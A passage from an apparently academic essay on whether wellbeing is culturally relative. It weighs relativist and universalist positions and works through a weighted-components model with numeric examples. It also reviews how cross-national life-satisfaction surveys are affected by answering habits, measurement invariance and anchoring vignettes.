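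Fowers thinks this leaves two unacceptable options: applying a Western idea of flourishing to everyone, or concluding that only people in Western societies can really flourish. But there are other possibilities. For example, a Western account could be partly right, and people in Egypt could do well by its standards. Fowers rejects complete relativism, as he says many anthropologists do, because it would leave no way to compare ideas of flourishing or discuss them across cultures. He is looking for a general account that draws on many cultures from the start.

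Christopher's criticism of Ryff's scale is convincing. Anyone who counts concern for others' expectations as a defect should argue for that view, not just build it into a score. (Ryan and Deci's idea of autonomy is less vulnerable to this criticism, because it allows a woman to follow her parents' expectations autonomously if she endorses them.) But if the scale misjudges the woman who stayed, it is wrong about what is good for her, and a better account might get this right. Relativists need the stronger claim that no account could be right for everyone, which the faults of a few American models don't establish.

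### Happiness as the common measure

In *Against Happiness* (2023), Flanagan, LeDoux and colleagues criticise what they call the happiness agenda, the view that governments should make happiness their main goal. The economist Richard Layard, one of its supporters, holds that happiness is the supreme good because, unlike any other good, it is obviously good. Paul Frijters and colleagues would rank government programmes by how much happiness they produce for their cost, and fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out.

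Flanagan and colleagues argue that people who want governments to promote happiness wrongly assume that everyone knows what it is, that everyone wants it, and that a government can therefore promote it without taking sides. When Confucius wrote of joy, he meant the joy that comes from living in the right way, with friendship and family affection. In Buddhist thought, a person without compassion is not truly happy even if he believes he is. Thomas Aquinas dismissed contentment as the common crowd's idea of happiness. Bhutan is famous for promoting happiness, but Flanagan and colleagues point out that the conception of happiness in its constitution is thoroughly Buddhist.

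They also argue that the value of many goods does not depend on happiness. Rights would be worth having even if they made people unhappy, and treating someone's depression is worthwhile even if it only makes him less depressed rather than happy.

Their third complaint is about the measurements. In Gallup's daily surveys of the St Louis area, the people who reported the least stress lived in mostly Black neighbourhoods with poor health, high crime and low life expectancy. Flanagan and colleagues suspect that residents have adapted to their circumstances, or do not feel free to say how badly things are going.

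They draw a similar lesson from immigrants, whose average happiness some researchers find soon approaches that of people born in the country. Since other research finds that immigration does harm that lasts for generations, they conclude that self-reported happiness is uninformative. This argument is risky because immigrants may suffer serious harm and still gain enough to make up for it, and because researchers who dismiss self-reports whenever they conflict with other evidence will never learn anything new from them.

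None of this amounts to relativism about wellbeing. Flanagan and colleagues say that they are criticising happiness and that wellbeing is a much broader idea. They also hold that rights, justice and sustainable development limit the pursuit of happiness everywhere. The philosopher Bai Tongdong, endorsing the book, credits them with showing that happiness is relative while insisting that some human goods are universal.

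The book includes replies by four critics. Flanagan and colleagues titled their last chapter "Universal Rights, Sustainable Development, and Happiness: Two out of Three Ain't Bad". The economist Jeffrey Sachs replies with "Three out of Three Is Better", which restores happiness as a goal. The philosopher Jennifer Frey's title, "On Ersatz Happiness", suggests a different worry, that what people now call happiness is a poor substitute for the real thing.

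The other two critics are Markus and Tsai, whose research supplies much of the evidence that cultures differ. In their replies, Markus discusses why it matters to analyse and assess happiness, and Tsai discusses how the Gallup World Poll could improve our understanding of happiness in different cultures. So people who think happiness varies with culture may still want to measure it. Flanagan and colleagues make a strong case against using happiness as the only measure of how people are doing, but they give governments little reason to ignore it.

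### How much cultural difference changes

In *Cultural differences and philosophical accounts of well-being*, Tiberius counts Christopher among the psychologists who reject any universal notion of wellbeing. She answers them by distinguishing a formal analysis of wellbeing from a substantive account of what is good for people.

A desire theorist's analysis, for instance, can be true in both Seoul and Chicago even if people in the two cities want different things. Christopher could object that the analysis again makes the individual the judge.

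That objection may count against particular analyses, but it is hard to see how it could count against having any shared notion of wellbeing. A relativist who says that staying at home is good for the woman but would not be good for her friend applies the same notion to both, since otherwise the two claims would be about different subjects.

Tiberius's conclusion seems right, but it offers universalists little support. Two people can mean the same thing by "good for her" and still have almost no goods in common. Most relativists care more about the list of goods than about the analysis.

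### Dissenters

If a culture's ideal determines what is good for its members, someone has to say what that ideal is, and the members may disagree. Flanagan and colleagues devote a chapter of *Against Happiness* to such a disagreement in China, between feminists and defenders of Confucian tradition. The feminists draw on communist and Enlightenment ideas of liberation and hold that people cannot flourish without justice and equality between the sexes. The traditionalists base the good life on the family and on children's love and respect for their parents. The two sides argue mainly about equality and rights and hardly mention happiness.

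Flanagan, Letourneau and Zhao describe similar conflicts elsewhere. In Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia, people who want to develop natural resources disagree with indigenous people who aim to live in harmony with nature, and the two sides have argued over whether Mother Earth can have constitutional rights. The conflict can also occur within one person. People who leave the Chinese countryside for Shenzhen adopt much of the city's modern picture of the good life but also feel they have lost something good from home.

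If a relativist lets the majority decide what is good for people in a culture, a Chinese feminist would be wrong about her own good simply because most people around her disagreed. If she won enough of them over, equality would become good for her, even if nothing in her own life had changed. It would also make little sense for her to argue that equality had been good for women all along, which is presumably what she believes.

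MacIntyre suggests a better answer, because he sees a living tradition as a long argument about its own goods. On this view, the ideal that counts might be the one that members of a culture would settle on if they argued the matter through and listened to everyone, including dissenters such as the daughters. But many traditions have never accepted that daughters should have an equal say, so a relativist who requires it is relying on a standard from outside those traditions.

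### Where one culture ends

The relativist could say instead that Chinese feminists have a culture of their own, but this raises the question of how to draw the boundaries between cultures. Flanagan and colleagues ask whether immigrants who want to be happy should fit into the dominant culture, the one closest to their own values, or that of their neighbourhood. The problem is harder for a relativist about wellbeing, because on her view the choice of culture determines what is good for immigrants, not only how they can get it.

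Suppose a woman grew up in Los Angeles with Korean parents, belongs to a Methodist church and works at a software company. The groups she belongs to may have different ideals, and she may accept only part of each. The relativist can keep choosing smaller groups until one fits her exactly, but that group will probably have one member. The view would then be that her good depends on her own values, which is no longer cultural relativism, though many philosophers accept something like it.

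Thin (2018), in *Qualitative Approaches to Culture and Well-Being*, says that qualitative research has mainly contributed a picture of wellbeing as a diverse, fluid and elusive set of feelings and evaluations, with no essence that a number could capture. If he is right, both a single wellbeing score for all of humanity and a fixed ideal for each culture look naive.

Vague boundaries between cultures do not alone refute relativism, since languages have vague boundaries too, and what counts as a grammatical sentence still depends on the language. But people can speak two languages without deciding which is correct. The woman in Los Angeles has to decide how much of her life to give to her parents, and if her cultures differ on this, relativism does not determine which one she should follow.

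### Whether a culture's ideal can be mistaken

Suppose a town expects widows to live in seclusion for the rest of their lives, and everyone there, including the widows, thinks this is the best life for a widow. If the town's ideal settles what is good for them, a visitor who thinks seclusion is bad for them is mistaken. The relativist can say that a particular widow fails to live up to the ideal, but not that the ideal is bad for widows.

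This is hard to accept because individuals can clearly misjudge their own lives. Fowers gives the examples of a self-satisfied criminal and a moral paragon who is too hard on herself. If one person can be wrong about this, it is unclear why a whole town could not be.

Relativists can allow that an ideal is mistaken if it rests on a factual error or fails to produce what its followers want from it. But what they want is often disputable. For example, Stoics, Buddhists and Daoists have recommended living in the present. Flanagan, Letourneau and Zhao mention findings that people who think about the future do better on standard measures of wellbeing, in both individualist and collectivist countries. A Buddhist could reply that doing well on measures such as the Gallup World Poll was not his aim.

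Relativism also fits poorly with what many traditions teach. Aquinas thought that perfect happiness lay in the next life, and he meant this to apply to everyone, not only to Christians in thirteenth-century Europe. A Buddhist who values compassion for all living beings is unlikely to think that compassion is good only for Buddhists. A relativist who treats each ideal as correct for its own culture has to say that most people who hold these ideals are wrong about how widely the ideals apply. Daoists come closer to relativism, since they question whether there is any definite best way to live, but that doubt seems to apply within a culture as much as between cultures.

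### Wong's limited relativism

The philosopher David Wong defends a kind of relativism under which some ways of life can be mistaken. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature and the purposes of morality rule out many candidates. Morality helps people cooperate and lead worthwhile lives. People are partly selfish but can also care about others, and they tend to stop helping those who never help in return. Any adequate morality therefore needs some norm of reciprocity.

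Wong also thinks a morality must be justifiable to the people who live under it without relying on falsehoods. A society that keeps women subordinate by teaching that they are naturally less intelligent would fail this test.

Within these limits, sound moralities can rank the same values differently: one may put community first, while another may give priority to individual rights. Wong says that people who understand a rival morality well may feel what he calls moral ambivalence. They see how reasonable people could live by it and become less confident that their own is the only right one.

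Wong's theory is about morality, so applying it to wellbeing takes a further step, which a finding reported by Flanagan, Letourneau and Zhao may help with. In every tradition their contributors studied, people thought a life well lived had to be moral by the tradition's own standards, though they disagreed about what morality demands. If a good life must be moral, and there are several sound moralities, then there are several kinds of good life. But this argument works better for a life well lived than for wellbeing, since a dutiful life can be admirable and still go badly for the person living it.

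If one takes the step anyway, Wong's view has less trouble with dissenters and bad ideals than full relativism does. The widows can ask whether anyone could justify their seclusion to them without relying on falsehoods. The boundaries between cultures also matter less, because the woman in Los Angeles can draw on more than one sound way of life.

However, the rule about falsehoods may exclude too much. Jains question whether bodily health matters as much as standard accounts of wellbeing suggest, partly because of their beliefs about the soul. If those beliefs are false, the rule, read strictly, would exclude the Jain ideal and many other religious ideals. Wong could apply the rule only where a false belief leads to serious harm, but then he would need an account of harm that holds in every culture. Doyal and Gough's is an obvious candidate. This change would make limited relativism more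 plausible, but it would also seem to make it more dependent on a universalist account of needs.

A relativist of this kind can say that the woman is right to count peace at home as part of her good, that her friend is right to count his career as part of his, and that there may be no further fact about whose life is better. Shweder could say nearly the same and call it universalism. He and the relativist would still disagree about whether her upbringing makes family harmony good for her, or only enables her to enjoy something that would be good for anyone who had learned to take part in it. The argument from practices supports the view that her upbringing only enables her to enjoy this good more clearly than it supports the relativist's view.

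## Middle positions: shared components with local weights

Wong approaches the question as a relativist and Shweder as a kind of universalist, but both think that people everywhere draw on many of the same goods and may reasonably rank them differently. Most psychologists who write about culture believe something similar. The view that well-being is "partly universal and partly cultural" can mean at least three things, which lead to different advice about how to live.

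### What is shared and what is local

On the local-means view, which Doyal and Gough hold, people everywhere have the same needs but meet them in different ways. On the local-weights view, the same components make up wellbeing everywhere, but cultures differ in how much each component counts relative to the others. On the local-content view, only the form of wellbeing is the same for everyone. For example, wellbeing might consist in fulfilling one's own values, many of which people learn from their culture.

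| View | What is shared | What is local | When the woman who stayed with her parents chose well for herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local means | Needs | Ways of meeting them | If life at home meets her needs at least as well as the job abroad would |
| Local weights | Components of wellbeing | How much each counts | If the harmony she kept counts for more than the satisfaction she gave up |
| Local content | The form of wellbeing | What fills it | If staying fulfils her values better than leaving |

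The local-content view leaves the most room for difference. Researchers who measure wellbeing by life satisfaction rely on something like it, because they let people judge their lives by whatever standards they like. These researchers often call this democratic. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020) reply in *Well-Being and Pluralism* that it is democratic only in a very limited sense, because nobody asks respondents what wellbeing means to them, and respondents have no way to reject the idea that a life is the sort of thing one can be satisfied with.

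Lomas combines local means with local weights in his "universal relativism". He thinks all societies have arrangements, such as housing, marriage and religion, for meeting needs like safety, love and meaning, but that their forms vary widely. He also lists five things that affect wellbeing everywhere (family relationships, finances, work, community and friends, and health), but says that local history, values and politics alter their effects. Marriage may improve wellbeing more in individualist countries, where people tend to have less support from others, and losing a job may be harder to bear where people have a strong work ethic.

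These are claims about causes, and a cause can have a stronger effect in one country than in another for reasons unrelated to ideals. Lomas cites European research in which the harm from unemployment depended heavily on a country's welfare system. Generous benefits make it easier to be out of work, but they needn't change anyone's idea of a good life.

Lun and Bond (2015), in *Achieving Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, tried to connect such differences directly to culture. They used answers from 65,025 people in 50 nations about their health, satisfaction with their finances, trust in people close to them and sense of control over events. All four predicted subjective wellbeing across the whole sample. But how strongly financial satisfaction and trust predicted it depended on what people in a nation thought children should learn, such as whether to direct themselves or attend to others.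 The links with financial satisfaction and health also varied with age, so culture isn't the only thing that changes local weights.

Lun and Bond's statistical weights describe how well one answer predicts another, which may differ from how much something counts in a good life. In a country without sick pay, money could strongly predict satisfaction even if nobody there considered money part of living well.

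Shweder's "universalism without the uniformity" comes closer to a local-weights view of what wellbeing consists of, because it is about which valuable ends a culture puts first. These ends conflict. For example, a society that leaves every decision to the individual cannot also give elders the final word. Weights can express how much a culture cares about each end, but what people have to give up depends on the options open to them.

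In a similar Chinese proposal, *Relational Well-Being in Non-WEIRD Societies*, Xie, Mao and Leong (2026) divide relational wellbeing into four parts: belonging, fulfilling one's roles and obligations, harmony with others, and living morally within one's society. They think that individual and relational components matter in all cultures, but that Chinese traditions give the relational ones more prominence and describe them in more detail. In one of their examples, Western psychologists often ask people to reflect on what they are grateful for, while people in China often express gratitude by returning the favour (*baoda*).

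Xie and colleagues also claim that relationships are part of wellbeing itself, and that leading Western theories treat them mainly as a resource for the individual. This fairly describes some theories, but less so Seligman's, which counts relationships as one of five components of wellbeing. Their own list raises a different problem, because someone can fulfil every obligation and live morally while her life goes badly for her. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that strong obligations can lead to strain and suppressed emotion. Their article is conceptual and doesn't measure how much more weight Chinese people give to relationships than other people do.

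### A weighted model

The local-weights view is the easiest of the three to state precisely. Give each component of wellbeing a level, x, and a weight, w. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. Some components may also have a floor, f, which is a minimum level that no gain elsewhere may buy out. Then:

overall wellbeing = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, provided that each x is at least as high as its floor

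Suppose the woman with the job offer considers only two components, her satisfaction with life and harmony in her family, and scores both from 0 to 10. Taking the job (option A) would give her 8 for satisfaction and 5 for harmony. Staying (option B) would give her 6 and 8. Which option is better for her depends on how much weight each component gets.

| Weight of satisfaction | Weight of harmony | A: take the job | B: stay | Better option |
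|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 7.2 | B |

To find where the ranking flips, call the weight of satisfaction w, so that the weight of harmony is 1 − w, and set the two totals equal:

8w + 5(1 − w) = 6w + 8(1 − w)

This gives w = 0.6. She does better to leave if w is higher and to stay if it is lower. The woman and her friend could therefore agree on what each choice would bring and still disagree about which is better for her. They could also agree about the choice while weighting satisfaction differently. If she puts its weight at 0.4 and he puts it at 0.55, both should conclude that she is better off at home.

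Sometimes the weights do not affect which option is better. Suppose a firm near her parents offers her a job that would give her 7 for satisfaction and 9 for harmony. This beats staying in her present job by exactly one point, whatever the weights, because it is one point better on both components. In general, an option that is better on every component has the higher total, because no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Treating a mother's depression, for example, may improve her health, her satisfaction and her relations with her family. A universalist and a relativist who accept the same components would then have no reason to disagree about whether the treatment is good for her.

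A floor works differently from a large weight. If harmony has a floor of 6, the job abroad is ruled out even if satisfaction has a weight of 1 and the job would raise her satisfaction to 10. This is plausible for something like nutrition, since no amount of cheerfulness makes up for starvation. It is much less plausible for family harmony, because her parents could block any plan they disliked by quarrelling with her until harmony fell below 6.

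Floors therefore fit best where there is independent evidence that anyone would suffer serious harm below them, as with Doyal and Gough's needs. Even then, the difference between 5.9 and 6 can decide the whole assessment, and a person may have no option that meets every floor. A refugee, for example, may have to choose between a safe camp without schools and a dangerous city with them. The model would need a further rule for such cases, perhaps that she should choose the option with the smallest shortfall.

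### Where the weights come from

In *Introduction to a Culturally Sensitive Measure of Well-Being*, Krys, Haas and colleagues (2022) calculated weights for 49 countries. They used the actual and ideal ratings that 12,888 people gave on the four questionnaires of the *Happiness Meanders* project. For each country, they divided the average ideal rating for each component by the total for all four. Average ideals of 6, 7, 7 and 8, for example, would give weights of 21.4%, 25%, 25% and 28.6%. They then multiplied each person's actual scores by the weights for the country where that person lived.

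If people in a country idealised all four components equally, each would have a weight of 25%. The actual weights were very close to that.

| Component | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Own life satisfaction | 22.5% (Japan) | 25.5% (Czech Republic) |
| Family's life satisfaction | 24.4% (Ghana) | 26.4% (Ukraine) |
| Own interdependent happiness | 23.8% (Czech Republic) | 25.6% (Ghana) |
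| Family's interdependent happiness | 24.6% (Portugal) | 27.1% (Japan) |

Even a country with the highest weight for each kind of satisfaction would give the two a combined weight of only 52%. In the example, the woman does better to leave only if satisfaction has a weight above 60%. If her satisfaction and harmony scores stand for the two types of questionnaire, the weights in all 49 countries would favour staying.

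Krys and colleagues compared countries' ranks on their weighted measure with their ranks on personal life satisfaction alone. Thirty-six countries moved by fewer than three places, and twelve moved by three or more. Malaysia moved by 19 places, Norway by 15 and France by 13. Nearly all the movement must come from adding the other three questionnaires, although Krys and colleagues attribute it partly to the local weights. If Japanese people scored three-quarters of a point lower on personal satisfaction than on each of the other components, replacing equal weights with Japan's own would raise the country's average by less than 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 9.

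Countries with more individualist cultures scored higher on personal life satisfaction, after allowing for GDP per person, but they did not score reliably higher on the combined measure. Krys and colleagues suggest that the combined measure may therefore be less biased towards individualist values. That may be right, but the weaker link is an improvement only if individualism doesn't really make people's lives better. They describe their measure as a slight but important improvement in practice and a larger one in principle.

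The weights may be so similar partly because of how Krys and colleagues calculated them. An ideal level is how much of something people would choose, which differs from how much it matters to them. Someone might think a perfect person would be only moderately satisfied, but that anything less would be a disaster. Dividing each ideal by the total of all four also compresses the differences. Even if people gave one component the lowest possible ideal, 1, and the other three the highest, 9, the first would still get a weight of 3.6%.

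The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball infer weights from stated preferences instead. They ask people to choose between pairs of hypothetical situations that differ in several aspects of wellbeing. Each choice gives some information about how much of one aspect a person would give up for another. If the woman can't decide between the job abroad and staying, then two points of satisfaction are worth three points of harmony to her, so satisfaction has a weight of 0.6. If she prefers to stay, the weight is below 0.6.

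This method measures trade-offs directly, but hypothetical choices are easier to make than real ones. People also choose for reasons other than their own wellbeing. If the woman prefers to stay because she thinks she owes it to her parents, the method will record a high weight for harmony, even though she may believe she is giving up some of her own good. Researchers could ask her which option would be better for her, but she may not separate that question from how she ought to live.

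A third approach is to let people set the weights themselves. The OECD's Better Life Index compares countries on eleven topics, including housing, income, health and life satisfaction. Visitors to its website rate the importance of each topic from 0 to 5, and the ranking of countries changes accordingly. Someone who gives health a 5 and every other topic a 3 gives health about 14% of the total weight, compared with about 9% if all eleven ratings were equal. Visitors can see how much a country's rank depends on the weights. But they choose to take part, so their average ratings may not represent the views of their compatriots.

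Ratings of importance are also hard to interpret, because a weight depends on the scales used to measure the things it compares. A person who says that health matters more than income presumably doesn't mean that avoiding one cold matters more than doubling her salary. To turn her answer into a weight, researchers have to specify how much health they are comparing with how much income, which stated-preference questions do and ratings from 0 to 5 don't.

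All three methods also require each component to be the same thing in different places. Gardiner and colleagues found that answers to an American happiness scale were less consistent in countries less like the United States. If "happiness" means something different in Nairobi and Chicago, the weights for happiness in the two cities aren't comparable.

### Does one theory fit everyone?

Philosophers have a related dispute about "invariabilism", but they use the word for two different claims. In *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, Fletcher (2009) uses it for the claim that anything good in itself for someone in one context must be good for people in every other context. He rejects this claim and imagines a prisoner who has lived in solitude and misery. Shortly before the prisoner dies, a well-meaning person leaves him a note that says gorillas cannot swim. If knowledge always makes a life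 go better, the note has made the prisoner's life slightly better, which is hard to believe.

An invariabilist might reply by defining the goods more narrowly, as knowledge of important truths rather than all knowledge, or as pleasure that does not rest on a false belief rather than all pleasure. Fletcher objects that this confuses what benefits a person with the conditions under which it does so. He also doubts that the narrower goods benefit people in every context, since learning how the universe began may not improve a destitute person's life. And a philosopher who wrongly believes she has solved a problem may still benefit from some of the pleasure that belief gives her.

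The simple weighted model is invariabilist in this sense, because every extra point of harmony adds the same amount. A family might increase harmony by agreeing never to mention an uncle's violence. On Fletcher's view, we can deny that this harmony is good for the family's members while still thinking that harmony is often good for people. Changing the local weight would not solve the problem, since the silence would count as a benefit under any positive weight, so the model would need conditions on when a component counts.

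Fletcher's argument gives little support to cultural relativism, though. The conditions in his examples, such as malice and false belief, could be the same in all cultures. He stresses that a theory like his can contain general principles about when something is good for people.

Lin (2018), in *Welfare Invariabilism*, accepts that one account of well-being fits every being that can fare well or badly, even though such beings differ greatly in their natures and capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses "invariabilism" for this view. Invariabilism is compatible with Fletcher's view, because a single theory could apply to everyone and specify when pleasure counts. The theory could also have several components. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues that there are at least two basic goods or bads.

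A single theory could include local weights. For example, the theory that everyone's wellbeing is the sum of these components, weighted as their own culture weights them, applies equally to people in Kyoto and Kansas.

Another of Lin's arguments, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, poses a further problem for the middle positions. It concerns theories that apply only to beings with complex mental capacities, and so not to newborn babies. If such a theory were true of adults, someone could go from faring very well to faring neutrally or badly simply because he had acquired a new capacity. Lin finds this implausible and concludes that the true theory of adults' wellbeing requires only simple capacities. This seems to count against the view that wellbeing consists in fulfilling one's values, since a newborn has none. A defender could reply that values develop gradually out of a baby's likes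 and dislikes, so there is no abrupt change.

Local weights lead to a similar jump. Krys and colleagues assign weights by country of residence. Suppose a man scores 8 for satisfaction and 5 for harmony, and moves from a country where the weights are 0.7 for satisfaction and 0.3 for harmony to one where they are 0.4 and 0.6. When he becomes a resident, his wellbeing falls from 7.1 to 6.2, although nothing else in his life has changed. That may be acceptable in a statistic about countries, but it is not a believable account of what is good for him. The weights could instead depend on where he grew up or on what he himself cares about. If they depend on what he cares about, they are personal weights, and culture matters only through its influence on him.

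Mitchell and Alexandrova question whether there is a single thing for all these theories to describe. They distinguish two kinds of pluralism. Constitutive pluralists think that wellbeing has several components, none of which reduces to another. Conceptual pluralists think that there are several concepts of wellbeing, each appropriate in a different context. A nurse caring for dying patients and a planner designing a neighbourhood both want to know how people are doing, but they need to ask about almost entirely different things. Asking about access to sports facilities might help the planner, but it wouldn't help the nurse understand his patients.

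Mitchell and Alexandrova defend conceptual pluralism but allow that all uses of "wellbeing" may share something very general. They also see little difference between their view and a sufficiently flexible list of goods. If "friendship" and "health" mean different things for a dying patient and a city's residents, we learn little from a shared list until someone fills in the details. The same applies to components shared across cultures. "Harmony", for example, may look like a single component only because researchers have described it so generally.

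Most of the contexts they have in mind are not cultures. A nurse in Finland who cares for the dying may have a concept of wellbeing closer to a Kenyan nurse's than to a Finnish town planner's. If so, assigning weights country by country may miss more important differences.

They also want scientists to keep using various measures and methods, including interviews and fieldwork, instead of combining everything into one number. Their example is EQ-5D, a popular questionnaire that gives each state of health a single value. People rank the states so differently that many would probably reject the overall order. A country's average weights can hide disagreement in the same way. If half the population gives satisfaction a weight of 0.8 and the other half 0.3, the average is 0.55, and staying at home comes out slightly ahead, even though half the population should strongly prefer to leave and the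 other half to stay.

Mitchell and Alexandrova's warning about single scores is well founded, but people often have to make one decision even when several measures conflict. The woman can decide whether to take the job without calculating anything, but in deciding she gives some considerations more weight than others.

### Could any evidence count against the model?

A critic may say that the weighted model can explain anything. If people in one country stay with their parents and people in another leave, a researcher can always say that the first group gives harmony more weight. If the researcher can choose any weights, only someone who picks an option that is worse on every component would contradict the model. Even then, the researcher could add a new component, such as loyalty or adventure, on which that option does better.

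The objection is fair if researchers infer weights from a choice and then use them to explain the same choice. They can avoid this by using some choices to predict others. Leaving floors aside, suppose the woman decides to stay, which implies that her weight for satisfaction is below 0.6. Later she prefers a life with 9 for satisfaction and 4 for harmony to one with 7 and 6, which requires a weight above 0.5. The model predicts that she will also prefer 9 and 5 to 6 and 6, since that requires only a weight above 0.25. If she doesn't, either her weights have changed or her good isn't a simple weighted sum of the two.

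Researchers can also look for evidence about culture that does not come from people's wellbeing scores. Lun and Bond measured what people in each nation wanted children to learn. Their model was at some risk of failing, because these goals might have had nothing to do with the links between wellbeing and finances or trust. Krys and colleagues likewise measured ideals separately from actual lives. Their weighted measure correlated slightly more strongly with positive emotions than life satisfaction did (averages of 0.46 and 0.43), but slightly less strongly with negative emotions. This comparison tests the extra questionnaires much more than the weights. A better test would be whether a country's own weights predict anything better than equal weights or another country's, but weights this similar could hardly pass it.

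### When deprivation shapes the weights

Even weights that predict choices accurately may be a poor guide to what is good for people, because what people care about depends partly on what they lack. This can make people with the same values appear to have different ones. Suppose everyone's wellbeing is the sum of the logarithms of their income and friendship scores. The value of a small gain in either score is then inversely proportional to its current level. Someone who scores 2 on income and 8 on friendship benefits four times as much from a little more income as from the same increase in friendship, so her weights for small changes are 0.8 for income and 0.2 for friendship. For someone with the scores reversed, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

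If the first person lives in a poor village and the second in a rich suburb, survey researchers could easily mistake this for a cultural difference. A universalist would expect the villagers' weights to move towards the suburb's as the villagers became richer. To find out whether values differ too, researchers would have to compare people from different cultures who have similar incomes and friendships, or estimate how the value of each good changes with how much of it people already have.

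Deprivation can also have the opposite effect, because people who have adapted to going without something may give it very little weight. Suppose women in a region have come to give education a weight of 0.05 and harmony a weight of 0.6. Raising education from 2 to 8 would then improve their wellbeing only as much as raising harmony by half a point. A government that used their weights could decide that schools for girls were hardly worth building and say it was respecting local values.

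Floors are the best protection against this, because they don't depend on what people have come to expect. A floor for education would require the government to provide schooling before it considered anyone's weights. But floors work only for goods that people need everywhere, and they leave open how much weight to give education above the floor. Nussbaum's test suggests setting that weight by asking women in the region who have been to school, or who have daughters in school, instead of averaging everyone's answers.

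People can also easily suspect deprivation where there is little evidence of it. About 85% of Krys and colleagues' participants were students, so severe poverty probably doesn't explain why the Japanese participants gave family harmony slightly more weight than others did. For the same reason, the participants' weights are very weak evidence of what people without enough food or schooling would choose.

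## Whether survey differences reflect conditions, answering habits or ideals

Universalists and relativists both rely on survey answers, so both need to know why the answers differ between countries. *Migration as a Test of the Happiness Set Point Hypothesis* (Helliwell, Bonikowska and Shiplett, 2016) uses World Values Survey figures that put average life satisfaction at 7.4 out of 10 in Western Europe and 5.5 in Eastern Europe. Eastern Europeans may have had harder lives at the time of the survey. Their lives may have been about as good, but they may be less inclined to choose high numbers. Or they may have judged their lives by a different idea of a good life.

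All three explanations could be partly true, but they call for different responses. If a country's average is low because lives there are hard, its government can do something about that. If it is low only because people avoid high numbers on surveys, the government has nothing to fix. If ideals differ between countries, the averages compare people who were judging their lives by different standards.

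### What each explanation predicts

| If the gap comes from | How people in the two countries rate the same described life | What happens to the score of someone who moves | What else should differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | About the same | It shifts towards the new country's average as her life changes | Health, income, safety, support from others |
| Answering habits | Lower where scores are low | It stays where it was until she picks up the new habit | Ratings of things that have nothing to do with her life |
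| Ideals | Often differently | It changes only if the new life fits her ideal better or worse, or if her ideal changes | Which parts of life go with a high score |

Ideals give the least definite predictions, because a modest ideal can raise or lower a score depending on the question. Someone with a modest idea of the best possible life should place themselves higher on the Cantril ladder. Krys and colleagues' finding that people in Japan have low ideals of satisfaction therefore doesn't explain Japan's middling ladder score and, if anything, makes it more puzzling. Low ideals could more easily explain low agreement with the statement that one's living conditions are excellent, since a person who doesn't aim for excellence may see no reason to claim it.

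Answering habits affect a country's average only if many people there share them. Veenhoven (2012) points out in *Cross-national differences in happiness* that most errors in answers about happiness are random and cancel out in large samples. If some Danes choose a 7 when they should have chosen an 8, and just as many do the reverse, Denmark's average stays the same, but a national custom of modesty would lower it.

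### When the same score means the same thing

Statisticians check for shared answering habits by testing for measurement invariance, the condition under which the same score means the same thing in different groups. They assume that each answer depends on how satisfied a person is, an unobserved quantity, in roughly this way:

answer = starting point + slope × satisfaction + error

The starting point and slope are properties of the survey question, and they may differ between countries. Suppose people in two countries all have an underlying satisfaction of 6. In one country the starting point is 0 and the slope is 1, so the average answer is 6. In the other, people are reluctant to agree with a particular statement, which lowers its starting point to −1, so the average answer is 5. The one-point gap is not evidence of a difference in their lives. If the second country's slope were 0.5 instead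 of 1, the same improvement in people's lives would look half as large there.

Researchers usually test three levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions belong together as signs of one thing | The structure of the scale, but no scores |
| Metric | The slopes as well | How strongly satisfaction goes with other things, such as income |
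| Scalar | The slopes and the starting points | Average scores |

The five-statement Satisfaction with Life Scale usually reaches the metric level in comparisons of many countries, but often reaches the scalar level for only some of its statements, if at all. A finding that unemployed people are less satisfied than employed people in both Spain and Japan is therefore more reliable than a finding that Spaniards are more satisfied than the Japanese. This helps universalists somewhat, since most of their evidence comes from comparisons within countries, but it is less helpful for ranking countries.

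Some scales have problems even at the first level. Gardiner and colleagues had independent translators put each version of their two happiness questionnaires back into English to catch discrepancies, yet answers to both were least consistent in Africa and the Middle East. Gardiner and colleagues suggest that the American and Japanese ideas of happiness, even together, may not cover how people everywhere understand it.

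Differences in slopes can also look like differences in ideals. Gardiner and colleagues cite research in which self-esteem predicted happiness less strongly in East Asia than in the West. A relativist needs evidence of metric invariance for both scales before concluding from this that thinking well of oneself matters less to a good life in East Asia. The correlation would also be weaker if the questions about self-esteem measured it less accurately there.

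The tests detect a problem when one question behaves differently from the others, such as a statement that Koreans agree with less than their other answers would suggest. But if people in a country mark themselves down by a point on every question, their answers still fit together, so the tests detect nothing and the statistical model treats these people as less satisfied. The tests also require several questions to compare, so researchers cannot use them to check the Cantril ladder, the single question on which the best-known ranking of countries is based.

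### Vignettes and calibration questions

To find a habit that affects all of someone's answers, researchers need people to rate the same thing. One option is an anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person whom respondents rate on the scale they use for themselves. A vignette might describe Anna, who is 45 and healthy and has a steady job and two close friends, but worries about the rent. Suppose the average ratings are as follows.

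| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Own life | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Anna's life | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Own life compared with Anna's | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Country A leads by 1.5 points on the raw scores. But people in country B place themselves one point above Anna, compared with half a point in country A. If Anna's life is the same in both countries, B ranks higher. Researchers apply the same idea with more elaborate models than this subtraction.

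Correcting reported life satisfaction for the vignettes can reverse the ranking of countries. Senik (2011), in *The French Unhappiness Puzzle*, discusses two studies where it did, one by Kapteyn and colleagues with Dutch and American respondents and one by Angelini and colleagues in ten European countries.

Senik isn't convinced that the corrected ranking is better. She argues that the French may rate an imaginary person's life lower than the Danes do because the French really would be less happy in that person's situation. If so, subtracting the difference would remove part of what the survey was meant to measure. Ideals raise a similar problem. People in country B may rate Anna low because the description mentions no family and they think a life without family is a poor one. The correction would treat this conviction as a habit in how they use the rating scale.

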